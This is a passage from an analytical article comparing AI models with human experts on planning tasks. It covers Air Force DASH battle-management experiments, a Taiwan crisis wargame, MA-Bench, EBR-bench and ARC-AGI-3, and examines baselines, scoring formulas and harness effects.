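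The information also differed. Kickstarter backers respond to a product's appeal, and language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people like to buy. The projects' results also arrived within weeks. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that their task leaves out rivals' reactions and the difficulty of carrying out a decision, both of which matter in most corporate strategy.

Part of the reversal could come from a difference between the tasks alone, since the tournament specified exactly what to predict while the battery simulation left the goal open. The results therefore don't yet show that these models judge well and act badly. Allen and McDonald's records might help separate the two explanations, because every manager had to forecast sales each year before seeing the results. If GPT-5's forecasts were accurate and its company still declined, the model's main problem was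 probably in choosing what to do. If it consistently underestimated demand for supercapacitors, its poor investments would have started with a misjudgment of the market.

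## What happens when military professionals are the comparison?

In September 2025, software competed with military planners in a US Air Force experiment called DASH-3. The software produced plans in less than a minute, while the planners typically took about 19 minutes. The Air Force judged 97% of the best tool's plans viable, compared with 48% of the planners' plans.

Two other studies drew on professionals, but neither can show whether people or models plan better. In a 2024 wargame, national security experts and models faced a crisis that had no best response. For *MA-Bench*, published in October 2026, planning experts wrote the marking scheme and checked the marker, but no human wrote a plan for the benchmark.

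### The best of several tools

At each Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software teams build tools for a small part of military decision-making, and air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, try them out. DASH-3 was about courses of action, sequences of steps that would carry out a commander's intent. A bomber, for example, can approach a target from several directions, and each route has its own risks and needs its own refuelling, reconnaissance and protection from air defences.

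Six companies and one Air Force team built the tools, and the operators came from the United States, Canada and Britain. The problems ranged from routine ones, such as planning an airstrike, to more obscure ones, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship adrift. The times and percentages come from the Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

The 97% is the best tool's score, while the 48% seems to cover the human plans as a group. Comparing the two favours the tools, which may also have differed a lot in quality. The Air Force does not appear to have published the other tools' scores, so a typical tool may have done no better than the people.

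Luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap. If 97% is a simple share of plans, rounded to a whole number, the best tool must have produced at least 29 plans, because one failure in 28 would round to 96%. By the same reasoning, people produced at least 21. Even at those minimums, the 95% intervals would be about 83% to 99% for the tool and 28% to 68% for the people. The human interval should probably be wider, since plans from the same crew tend to share mistakes.

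The tool probably did beat these operators at this task. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, gave several reasons in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately took the operators outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to work with unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data.

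Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing, including spreadsheets of how well different missiles and jammers worked. The crews often forgot or misremembered the details. Before the test, the company behind the best tool had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form its software could use. That is a legitimate way to get the best performance from a tool, but the crews don't seem to have had similar help. A well-organised reference table might have closed part of the gap without improving their planning skills.

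The winning tool may not have been a language model. Ohlund said the tools accounted for fuel, timing and routes, and conventional optimisation software can handle such problems. He also warned that language models might not know military jargon, which suggests that some teams used such models. But the Air Force kept the companies anonymous and has not described how the best tool worked, so the 97% is not a score for any known frontier model.

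A viable plan isn't necessarily a good one. In the supply problem, hauling from the first day is workable and breaks no rules, but it fails twice as often as the alternative when the defender raids the bridge. A grader who checks only whether a plan could work would pass both. The Air Force's public accounts don't define "viable and tactically valid", and they omit how many people took part, how many plans they wrote, who graded the plans and whether the graders knew which ones came from software.

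Ohlund did not present the tools as replacements for planners. He said that none was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps toward a plan a force can execute. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, described some of the software's output as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a starting point.

### As accurate as people, and sometimes wrong

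DASH-2, held in July 2025, produced a much less dramatic result. Its tools chose the best available weapon system for a given target. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reported that the software was as accurate as humans after only two weeks of development. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the same project, was more cautious that September, saying in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable".

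In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor, which the software might choose without allowing for cloud. Such a plan looks sensible to someone who hasn't checked the weather, so catching the error takes some expertise.

The two statements can both be true, because people also produce plans that don't work. But the Air Force published no human error rate for DASH-2, so "on par" could mean that both sides did well or that both did badly. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that a single fix would have raised one company's rate of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. This suggests there was plenty of room for improvement. It also shows how unstable these scores are, since one programming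 error could account for 20 points.

The software's lead is clearest in speed, though its size depends on how speed is measured. By Claude's figures, people produced three plans in 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, making it about 120 times as fast per batch and 400 times as fast per plan. Ohlund put the increase in speed at sixteenfold.

More plans also mean more checking. Two companies' tools each generated over 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, a battle manager would face about 90 faulty options for each problem, some with errors that are hard to see. The tools did rank their suggestions, so how often the top few were valid matters most in practice, but that figure does not seem to be public.

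The human baseline in the first event, DASH-1, has another problem, because all the battle managers had already practised by the time they used the new tools. They worked through one scenario without machine help and then similar scenarios with the tools. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that average decision time fell to a seventh and that machine errors were again about as common as human ones. Having half the crews start with the tools would have separated the effect of the software from the effect of practice.

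Later events have not yet produced a better comparison. In May 2026, the Air Force combined tools for three linked decisions in an experiment called MASH. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said the analysis was still under way. The only figure for output was one captain's estimate that a crew could finish five or six tasks in the time it had needed for one. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes operators who also served as expert evaluators, with the developers sitting directly behind them. If DASH-3 used a similar arrangement, its graders knew which plans came from software. Another DASH in mid-2026 included runs with and without the companies' tools, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no scores for either.

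### A crisis with no right answer

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models would make the same choices as experts. Unlike the DASH graders, they did not try to tell good plans from bad ones. The latest version of the study has 214 participants in 48 teams, while an earlier abstract mentions 107 participants. The participants had backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government or academic research, so not all of them were soldiers.

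Each team played senior American officials during a fictional crisis near Taiwan. Chinese militia boats were crowding a US aircraft carrier group, and the group's commander wanted permission to use a new AI-enabled defence system. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Each team recommended when the ships could fire and how much control to give the AI.

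In the second move, each team had to plan a response after the system killed Chinese fishermen, which happened regardless of what the team had recommended. Some teams faced a China that wanted calm, and others faced a China that was moving to take control of the seas around Taiwan. Over the two moves, teams could choose any number of 21 possible actions, from diplomacy to invasion.

The researchers gave the same game to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A single model played a whole team by reading descriptions of the players, writing out their discussion and then stating their decision. The researchers ran 80 simulated games for each setup. They prompted the model to behave as much like people as possible, so the study tested imitation rather than the models' own best advice.

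Lamparth and colleagues designed the game to have no best action, so choosing differently from the experts did not make a model better or worse.

On about half of the actions, the models chose an action about as often as the human teams did. The second column of numbers below shows how often a team that had leaned towards de-escalation in the first move chose aggressive actions in the second:

| Players | Actions with no significant difference from people (of 21) | Aggressive after a de-escalatory first move |
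|---|---|---|
| Human teams | – | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 86% |

GPT-3.5, the weakest of the three models, matched people on the most actions but was further from them than GPT-4 on the second measure. Similarity to experts therefore depends on the measure, and in this game it did not rise with a model's general ability.

"No significant difference" is also weak evidence of agreement. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, a gap of up to about 18 percentage points could go undetected for an action that half the teams choose, so some of the matching actions could differ quite a lot. The count gives every action equal weight, although firing on Chinese vessels matters far more than starting an information campaign.

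Where the models differed from people, some of the differences pointed in opposite directions. All three were more likely than the experts to tell the ships to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI pick targets while a human decided whether to shoot. In the second move, all three more often chose to increase domestic defence production.

The results depended on both the model and its instructions. GPT-3.5 was 23 percentage points more likely than either of the other models to open fire on Chinese vessels. When the researchers added the president's three priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels 17 points more often, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation. With the same priorities added, GPT-4 chose two of the hold-fire options less often, by 24 points each, but did not choose any other option more often.

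Having the model write a discussion before deciding generally made its choices more aggressive. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human teams, but GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than them. The discussions were unconvincing because the simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, which the researchers called "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the decisions. Human teams of pacifists and sociopaths would presumably have behaved differently from each other, so the models were poor stand-ins for particular people even where they matched the average.

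The aggression scores should be read with care because Lamparth and colleagues defined aggression broadly. They counted gathering foreign intelligence and preserving the status quo as aggressive, along with invasion. They acknowledge that this classification is subjective and use it only to compare players with one another.

These models are now several generations old, and newer ones have shown no consistent pattern. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study in which Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in nuclear crises. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence, and all-out nuclear attacks were rare.

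League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected something similar when AI players controlled two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. The two sides staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. This surprised the researchers, who then raised the stakes by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons. Their result could differ from the earlier ones because of the models, the scenario or the prompts. In both of these 2026 games, models played against models, so the results provide little evidence of how far current models are from human experts.

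### A marking scheme without a human score

*MA-Bench* does measure quality, and it tests much newer models. It covers mission analysis, the step in American military planning in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution, so a mistake here affects every later step. The staff lists its tasks and limits, separates facts from assumptions, and identifies what the commander still needs to know.

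Researchers at Scale AI and Data Machines built ten fictional crises. For each one, the model reads ten to twelve documents, some incomplete or contradictory, and writes a brief of at most 3,000 words. Experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail criteria for the ten briefs. Most describe something a brief should contain, and about an eighth describe a specific mistake, such as treating a tentative intelligence judgment as a confirmed fact.

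Of the 20 models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 did best, with 62% of the items right. Grok 4.6 got 58%, Claude Opus 5 got 56% and GPT-6 Astra got 53%. Claude Fable 5.1 got 49%, partly because its content filter cut off nine of its 50 briefs. There were only ten scenarios, so the differences between neighbouring models are too small to rank them reliably.

The researchers also calculate a weighted score:

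Score = (points for requirements met − penalties for mistakes) / points available

A critical requirement is worth nine points, an important one five and a useful detail two. Mistakes subtract five or nine points. A brief that earned all 16 points from one requirement of each kind would score 1, but one critical mistake would lower that to 0.44. Muse Spark scored 0.57. The ranking was almost the same without the weights.

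Models did much worse when the answer was not written down for them. The pass rates below cover 16 of the models and leave out the items about mistakes, so they are not directly comparable with the 62%:

| Where the answer comes from | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| One document states it | 58% |
| The planner must combine several facts | 49% |
| The planner must infer it | 33% |

The kinds of item ranked in the same order of difficulty for every model. One scenario illustrates the easiest and hardest kinds. In it, the United States has declared a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast to protect civilians. One document names seven governments that have offered help or might take refugees, but a brief by Claude Opus 5 mentioned only "willing regional partners". The same brief listed the Cuban government's weaknesses in one section and called for publishing evidence of killings in another, but it never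 explained how protecting civilians would weaken the government's hold on power, which was the inference the experts wanted.

About 60% of the failures were outright omissions like these, and fewer than 2% involved incorrect or unsupported content. These figures are approximate because they come from a keyword search of the marker's explanations, which left 28% of failures unclassified. Even so, a reader who looked only for errors would miss most of what was wrong with the briefs.

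The word limit explains some of the omissions. An average scenario has about 110 items to include, which leaves 27 words for each. Without the limit, weighted scores rose by about 0.10 on average, and Claude Opus 5 went from 0.51 to 0.70 and took first place. Models could therefore produce more of the required content than they fitted within the limit, so the capped test partly measures how well they select the most important items. Raising reasoning effort from low to high helped very little. It changed the scores of five models by at most 0.08 and did not always raise them.

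### Can the marker be trusted?

A language model, GPT-5.6, marked the briefs. To check its marking, four planners with professional military education independently marked 19 items in each of ten briefs, 190 items in all. They split two against two on 26 items. On the other 164, GPT-5.6 agreed with the majority 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.54.

The judge was slightly less reliable than a typical planner. The fairest check leaves out one planner at a time and compares both that planner and the judge with the majority of the other three. The planners averaged a kappa of 0.52 and the judge 0.46. It would be less fair to compare the judge's agreement with the majority of all four planners to the average kappa of 0.43 between pairs of planners, because a majority is a steadier target than one person and removing ties removes some of the hardest cases. The judge was about as reliable on inferred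 judgments as on stated facts, which makes the drop from 58% to 33% more believable.

The judge did worse at spotting mistakes. On 22 items about critical errors, the planners found the error in the briefs 9% of the time, while the judge found it 45% of the time. Confusing wording caused some of this disagreement, and the researchers corrected 13 such items before scoring the benchmark. Still, the finding that briefs contain about four listed mistakes each is less secure than the finding that they leave things out.

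Changing the judge changed the scores but hardly altered the ranking. On a shared set of briefs, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.53 with GPT-5.6 as the judge and 0.64 with Claude Opus 5. The researchers compared three judges, and none favoured its own model family by more than 0.03.

### Why 62% isn't a gap

The planners graded briefs written by models but wrote none themselves. A planning team takes a week or more to write a brief, and the researchers used their experts' time on the requirements instead. *MA-Bench* therefore has no human score, unlike *WGSR-Bench*, which also tested elite wargamers, and it is unclear whether 62% is above or below what a good staff would get.

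A human staff might not score close to 100%. It would face the same 27 words per requirement, and the experts who wrote the requirements could consult documents that the models never saw, including the lists of information requirements and event templates that a completed analysis would produce. Models did worst on this kind of material, passing 31% of items about what the commander needs to know and 38% of those about upcoming decision points. These steps require looking ahead, which may be hard for models, but another competent staff given the same packet might also choose different questions from those on the experts' list.

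The planners' disagreements when marking support the same conclusion, since a brief that satisfied one planner could fail with another. To supply the missing baseline, planning teams could write a few briefs under the same word limit, and the same judge could mark them without any sign of who wrote them. The judge would first need a new test on those briefs, because planners have so far checked it only on text written by models.

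## Do models learn an unfamiliar game as people do?

The elite wargamers, MBA students and military planners whom researchers compared with models all brought experience to the tests. Researchers can remove much of that advantage by choosing a game that hardly anyone knows and measuring how quickly each side learns it. Two benchmarks from 2026 do this. EBR-bench gives the player a full rulebook and at least ten attempts at one long board game, while ARC-AGI-3 gives no rules and only one attempt at each of many short puzzle games.

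When the benchmarks came out, frontier models scored far below the human reference on both. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored higher than the typical tested person on both. The early gaps were real, but the human scores behind them were weaker than they looked, and the size of Astra's lead depends partly on the harness.

### Thirty playthroughs without progress

EBR-bench uses Earthborne Rangers, the wilderness card game in which damage shortens the player's day. Epoch AI chose it because models are unlikely to have memorised such an obscure game, and because it needs very little spatial reasoning, which many models are bad at. A full campaign lasts 20 to 25 in-game days, but the benchmark covers only the first five, which take an experienced person two to four hours. It counts how many of 21 objectives the player achieves, each of which can be a completed mission, an unlocked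 reward or a notable event.

In the tests that Epoch AI published in July 2026, each model played these five days 10 or 30 times in a row. It had the rulebook, a card database and the map, and could keep notes. It was also told that only the last fifth of its playthroughs would count, so it could use the others to experiment. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 only because they started higher.

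The models also experimented very little. Before each playthrough, the player builds a deck of 24 cards, and Epoch AI estimates that the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest. The main choices (four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles) give 32 types of deck. A model with 30 playthroughs had 24 for practice, enough to try most types once, but each model used its most common type in 50% to 100% of its practice playthroughs. Newer models did not experiment more than older ones. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro rushed through its last four practice playthroughs to reach the ones that counted.

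Reusing one deck could make sense for a player who is learning to play it well, but these models did not get better at basic tactics either.

Epoch AI next gave the models a strategy guide containing all the advice that one experienced player could think of. With it, each model achieved 2 to 3.5 more objectives but was still well short of the human score of 20. Because the models played badly even with an expert's notes, poor note-taking was not the whole problem. A later guide that recommended a specific deck and listed the steps to follow raised scores by more, but following listed steps takes less planning than applying general advice.

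The harness could also have held the models back. A long run doesn't fit into a model's context window, so the software replaces older text with a summary. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the benchmark's methods page, compares two limits on how much text can build up before the software does this. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with the lower limit, a difference of almost three objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. The July tests used the lower limit, which worked better for both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, so this setting doesn't explain why they failed to learn.

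### A human score from one player's memory

The human score of 20 came from one experienced player's recollection of a recent playthrough. Epoch AI roughly guessed that beginners would complete 0 to 8 objectives on their first attempt, probably towards the lower end. If that guess is right, the models started out better than many new players would.

The July results showed that models didn't learn from practice. It was reasonable to assume that people would, but nobody had yet measured how quickly they improve at the game.

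Epoch AI tested this between mid-July and mid-August 2026 with 15 people from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators. Their experience of Earthborne Rangers and of other games varied. They played through a text-based interface on the same game engine as the models, with almost exactly the same information. Each had up to ten playthroughs and 60 hours. Epoch AI paid them $30 an hour, with a 25% increase for a score of at least 10, which it labelled "better than AI", and a 50% increase for a score of at least 15. The label suggests that the best models were scoring below 10 at the time.

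For both people and models, only the better of the last two playthroughs counted. This raises the expected score a little for both. People who wanted to stop early had to declare, before playing, that their next two playthroughs would be the scored ones, so nobody could stop after a lucky result and keep it.

Two people dropped out. The best score was a perfect 21, so the original human baseline of 20 was a fair estimate for a very good player. It was too high for a typical player, since Astra later beat the median person without always getting near 20. The participants knew benchmark researchers and were willing to spend dozens of hours on a card game, so a random sample of adults would probably do worse.

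### The card that Astra found

After GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, Epoch AI reported that frontier models now scored above the median person on average and occasionally matched the top person. Astra scored perfectly in more than half of its attempts, according to *Benjamin Ou*, the Epoch AI staff page for one of the benchmark's creators. It did so by exploiting a single card that let it avoid much of the game's difficulty, including managing damage and travelling efficiently.

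Epoch AI banned the card on September 22 because its researchers wanted to measure how well a model learns the whole game, rather than whether it finds "one weird trick." They also checked that the ban did not significantly affect the performance of several other strong models, to make sure older scores would remain roughly comparable.

However, there is a good case for counting Astra's discovery in its favour. The July article criticised models for exploring too few decks, and the purpose of exploring more is to find exceptionally strong cards like this one. Earlier models had played the same card without discovering how strong it was. The best human player also used it, and Epoch AI calls the approach legitimate.

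The ban also complicates the comparison with people, because the human scores, including the best of 21, predate it. Astra's published score comes from a game without the card. A model that scores below 21 under the new rules may therefore be playing no worse than the best person. A few new human playthroughs without the card would settle whether that is so.

### Measuring the gain from practice

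A model with a high score may have learned during its ten playthroughs, or it may have played well from the start. To distinguish these cases, Epoch AI compares the usual runs with shorter ones of only two playthroughs, in which the model must score straight away. The difference between the final scores is the gain from practice.

In July 2026, this gain was indistinguishable from zero or negative. Generality Labs, an outside auditor, suggested that one reason was the models' notes, which contained contradictions and were often filled with anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. The auditors proposed making the models reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping useful notes part of the skill it wants to measure.

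By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was gaining five objectives from practice in one experimental setting, and other frontier models were gaining two to three. Ou later named Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*. This seems inconsistent with Opus 5.5's earlier gain, although that gain came from a single setting and may not have held up in others.

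"Almost as much as humans" is also less exact than it sounds, if it uses the measure on the methods page. Epoch AI calculates a person's gain by subtracting the better of their first two scores from the better of their last two. People knew the early playthroughs wouldn't count, so they could have played them carelessly and appeared to learn more than they did. But Epoch AI reviewed the transcripts and found that people made an earnest effort from the beginning.

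Epoch AI writes that it can't measure people the same way it measures models, since nobody can play the game ten times and then start again as a beginner. But it could randomly assign some people to two playthroughs and others to ten. With only 13 players, the groups would have been too small to show much, so this design would need a larger and more expensive study.

### Games without instructions

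ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether a player can work out a game's rules and goal without written instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. The games avoid letters, numbers and familiar symbols. An easy first level introduces the controls, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

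Of the 135 games, 25 are public, and the foundation keeps the other 110 private so that developers can't prepare for them. It tests commercial models on 55 of the private games. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, these are harder than the public games for both people and machines.

The foundation tested 486 members of the public, without selecting them for any special skill. They attended 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco and had one attempt at each game, though they could restart a level. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes. About ten people tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept the game only if at least two of them finished every level.

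ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summarised the results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The two percentages measure different things. The human figure means a few people finished each game, while the AI figure is an average that also depends on how many actions the model used.

The typical person did much worse than 100%. ARC Prize's published counts for the 25 public games add up to 145 finished games in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one of the games finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. Even so, people were far ahead of the models of March 2026.

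### How actions become a score

For each level that a model completes, the foundation compares its number of actions with that of the median person who completed the level:

Level score = (person's actions / model's actions)²

A model can score up to 115% on a level by using fewer actions than the person. Only moves in the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them. Suppose the median person needs 20 actions:

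| Model's actions | Share of human efficiency | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 25 | 80% | 64% |
| 40 | 50% | 25% |
| 100 | 20% | 4% |
| 200 | 10% | 1% |

The last row is only an illustration, because the foundation normally stops a model once it has taken five times as many actions as the median person. In practice, a model therefore scores either zero or at least 4% on a level.

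Squaring the ratio penalises trial and error. A player who takes twice the usual number of actions to find a solution gets a quarter of the marks instead of half. The winner of a 2025 preview competition, a small neural network, learned which actions changed the picture and then tried as many promising ones as it could. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games.

Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last, for a total of 15. A model that completes the first three levels as efficiently as the median person and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. A model that completes all five but takes twice as many actions as the median person scores 25%, though many people would call it the better player because it finished the game.

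The formula also makes very low scores hard to interpret. At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. If every game had five levels, Opus 4.6 could have reached its score either by completing only the first level of about four of the 55 games at human efficiency, or by completing only the first level of 37 games with three times as many actions as a person. The same score could therefore come from a model that understands few of the games or from one that understands the basics of most but wastes moves.

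In April 2026, the foundation changed its human baseline from the second-best of about ten first-time players to the median player, to reduce the effect of luck. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, because a player who fell short of the baseline on one level couldn't reach 100% overall, even if they were far more efficient than the baseline on every other level.

These changes hardly affected models scoring near zero, but they could matter a great deal in the middle of the scale. If the second-best person needs 10 actions and the median person 15, the score of a model that uses 30 rises from 11% to 25% on that level with no change in its play.

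### From under 1% to 99.9%

A few months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra's predecessor scored 7.8%, according to Januschewsky's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). In September 2026, Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the higher score and calls the benchmark saturated.

ARC Prize ran both tests on the 55 private games it uses for commercial models. In its Standard harness, which is the same for every company, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations. Astra has several levels of reasoning effort, which control how much it thinks before it acts:

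| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

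Astra did better at every effort level when it could keep its earlier reasoning, and it usually cost about half as much. Its main handicap in the Standard harness seems to have been that it had to reconstruct its understanding of a game from its own notes.

Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's launch post reports the highest score at any effort level, which can overstate a model's performance. Reporting the highest score made little difference here, since even the lowest score with the Provider Adapter was 96.7%, and the choice of harness mattered far more.

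The Standard harness is fairer for comparing newer scores with those at launch, because it is closer to the launch conditions, when models had no tools and could carry only their last reply into the next turn. On that basis, the best score rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in a little over five months. For a comparison with people, the Provider Adapter seems fairer, since people don't forget their reasoning after every move. In that harness, Astra at max effort used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the median person.

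The models tested at the March launch might also have done better with more help. Researchers at Duke University used three public games to develop a harness that let a model run code to look back through its past moves. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but left it at 0% on yet another game. The launch scores therefore understated what Opus 4.6 could do in some games.

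People remained much cheaper. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while the foundation paid testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved. If people finished the private games as often as the public ones, each human solution would cost about $35. They probably finished fewer, which would raise the cost per solution and make the difference smaller.

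### What the custom tools did

Astra wrote its own tools in a separate test that did not count toward either headline score. The test used a harness called PRO-LONG, which let Astra run its own code. For a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote one program to find a route, then added others to handle combat and predict where the patrols would go. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what it saw. ARC Prize cautions that these results reflect the model and its tools together, since the human testers had nothing similar.

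In the two main harnesses, Astra relied on written notes, using a compact shorthand it invented for each game. The notes recorded where objects were, which rules governed them and which actions to take next. Other models had taken similar notes, but Astra's were more precise. One plan listed, in order, three changes to make to two coloured mechanisms. This is planning in a fairly ordinary sense, because the model worked out a sequence of moves before making them.

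Frontier models tended either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person. This contradicted the foundation's expectation that models might eventually solve the games but would need many more actions than people to explore them.

### How long do such gaps last?

This pattern helps explain why the score rose so abruptly. A model that takes four times as many actions as the median person to complete a level gets 6%, and one that takes the same number gets 100%. Later levels are worth more and build on earlier ones, so a model that starts to learn how the games work gains on several levels at once. A score below 1% was therefore a poor predictor of how much longer the gap would last.

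EBR-bench does not use a squared formula, and its gap also closed within months. The article that found no learning from practice appeared on July 1, 2026, and by October models were gaining several objectives from practice. Another difficult card game, Slay the Spire, shows a similar trend. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that frontier models were winning more than 90% of games at the easiest setting by October, though they could barely beat the game a few months earlier. At the hardest setting, the best model still won only 20%.

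Developers may have trained their models on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. The foundation believes that something similar happened with its two earlier benchmarks, on purpose or by accident. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the correct colour code for those puzzles even though its prompt hadn't mentioned it. Keeping the games private prevents a model from memorising them, but developers can still train it on thousands of imitations. The gains on EBR-bench and Slay the Spire, which are quite different games, make it less likely that such training accounts for all of Astra's improvement.

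WGSR-Bench and the battery simulation seem to have no published results for the models of late 2026. Given the rapid changes on these two benchmarks, the gaps they measured in 2025 may no longer exist.

### Mastery and discovery

In terms of the supply problem, EBR-bench is like fighting for the same town ten times, knowing all the rules. The commander can haul supplies in one attempt, repair the bridge in the next and find out how often the defender raids. This requires comparing strategies and remembering what worked. ARC-AGI-3 is like arriving without knowing that the attack needs supplies, or even that there is a town to take. The commander has to form a theory of the situation and test it in as few moves as possible.

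Neither benchmark is a complete test of strategic planning. In ARC-AGI-3, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and few mistakes are permanent because players can undo moves or restart a level. A bad deck in Earthborne Rangers can spoil a whole playthrough, but the player gets more attempts, which a company or an army rarely does. Neither benchmark has an opponent who also makes long-term plans.

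A model can also know a game's rules without playing it well. In the short text games of Battleday and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro won almost every time once it knew the rules. In Earthborne Rangers, the same model had the complete rulebook from the start and still played far below the expert's level in all 30 playthroughs. Knowing the rules was enough in the short games, but not in Earthborne Rangers, where an early choice of deck and many small losses determined the result hours later.

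## Why do models fall behind on longer plans?

Small losses that add up, as in Earthborne Rangers, are only one reason a model's score might fall as plans get longer. The supply problem can illustrate four. A commander who has chosen to repair the bridge might:

- miscount the loads on one day and again on another, until the attack is short of supplies (small errors that accumulate)
- forget that a raid closed the bridge yesterday (losing track of the state)
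- keep sending trucks to the closed bridge after seeing that none get through (failing to revise the plan)
- not know that the damaged road can still carry one load a day (missing knowledge)

Each of these does more harm in a long plan than in a short one, so a falling score alone doesn't identify the cause.

### What small errors add up to

If each step of a plan succeeds independently with probability r, and one failure ruins the plan, then a plan of n steps succeeds with probability rⁿ. A planner who gets 99% of steps right completes 61% of 50-step plans but 22% of 150-step plans.

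Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around to find the longest plan that succeeds at least half the time:

Length = ln(0.5) / ln(r)

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a plan of about 69 steps without a mistake. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% would barely show on a test of single steps, but it would give the model the same chance on a plan ten times as long, about 693 steps.

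The same arithmetic applies to WGSR-Bench, the wargame benchmark. Yin and colleagues write that models handled strategic sequences of 50 to 100 steps with 60–70% accuracy, but that accuracy fell to 35–40% beyond 150 steps. They attribute the fall to a specific difficulty in keeping a strategy coherent over a long context. If r is constant and accuracy is 65% at 75 steps, r is about 0.9943, which predicts the following:

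| Steps | Predicted accuracy | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75% | 60–70% for 50 to 100 steps |
| 75 | 65% (fitted) | |
| 100 | 56% | |
| 150 | 42% | 35–40% beyond 150 steps |
| 170 | 38% | |
| 250 | 24% | |

The fall can therefore be explained without assuming that models fail in some additional way on long plans. If the lengths of the benchmark's full campaigns were spread evenly from 150 to 250 steps, the formula would predict an average of 32%, slightly below what the models achieved.

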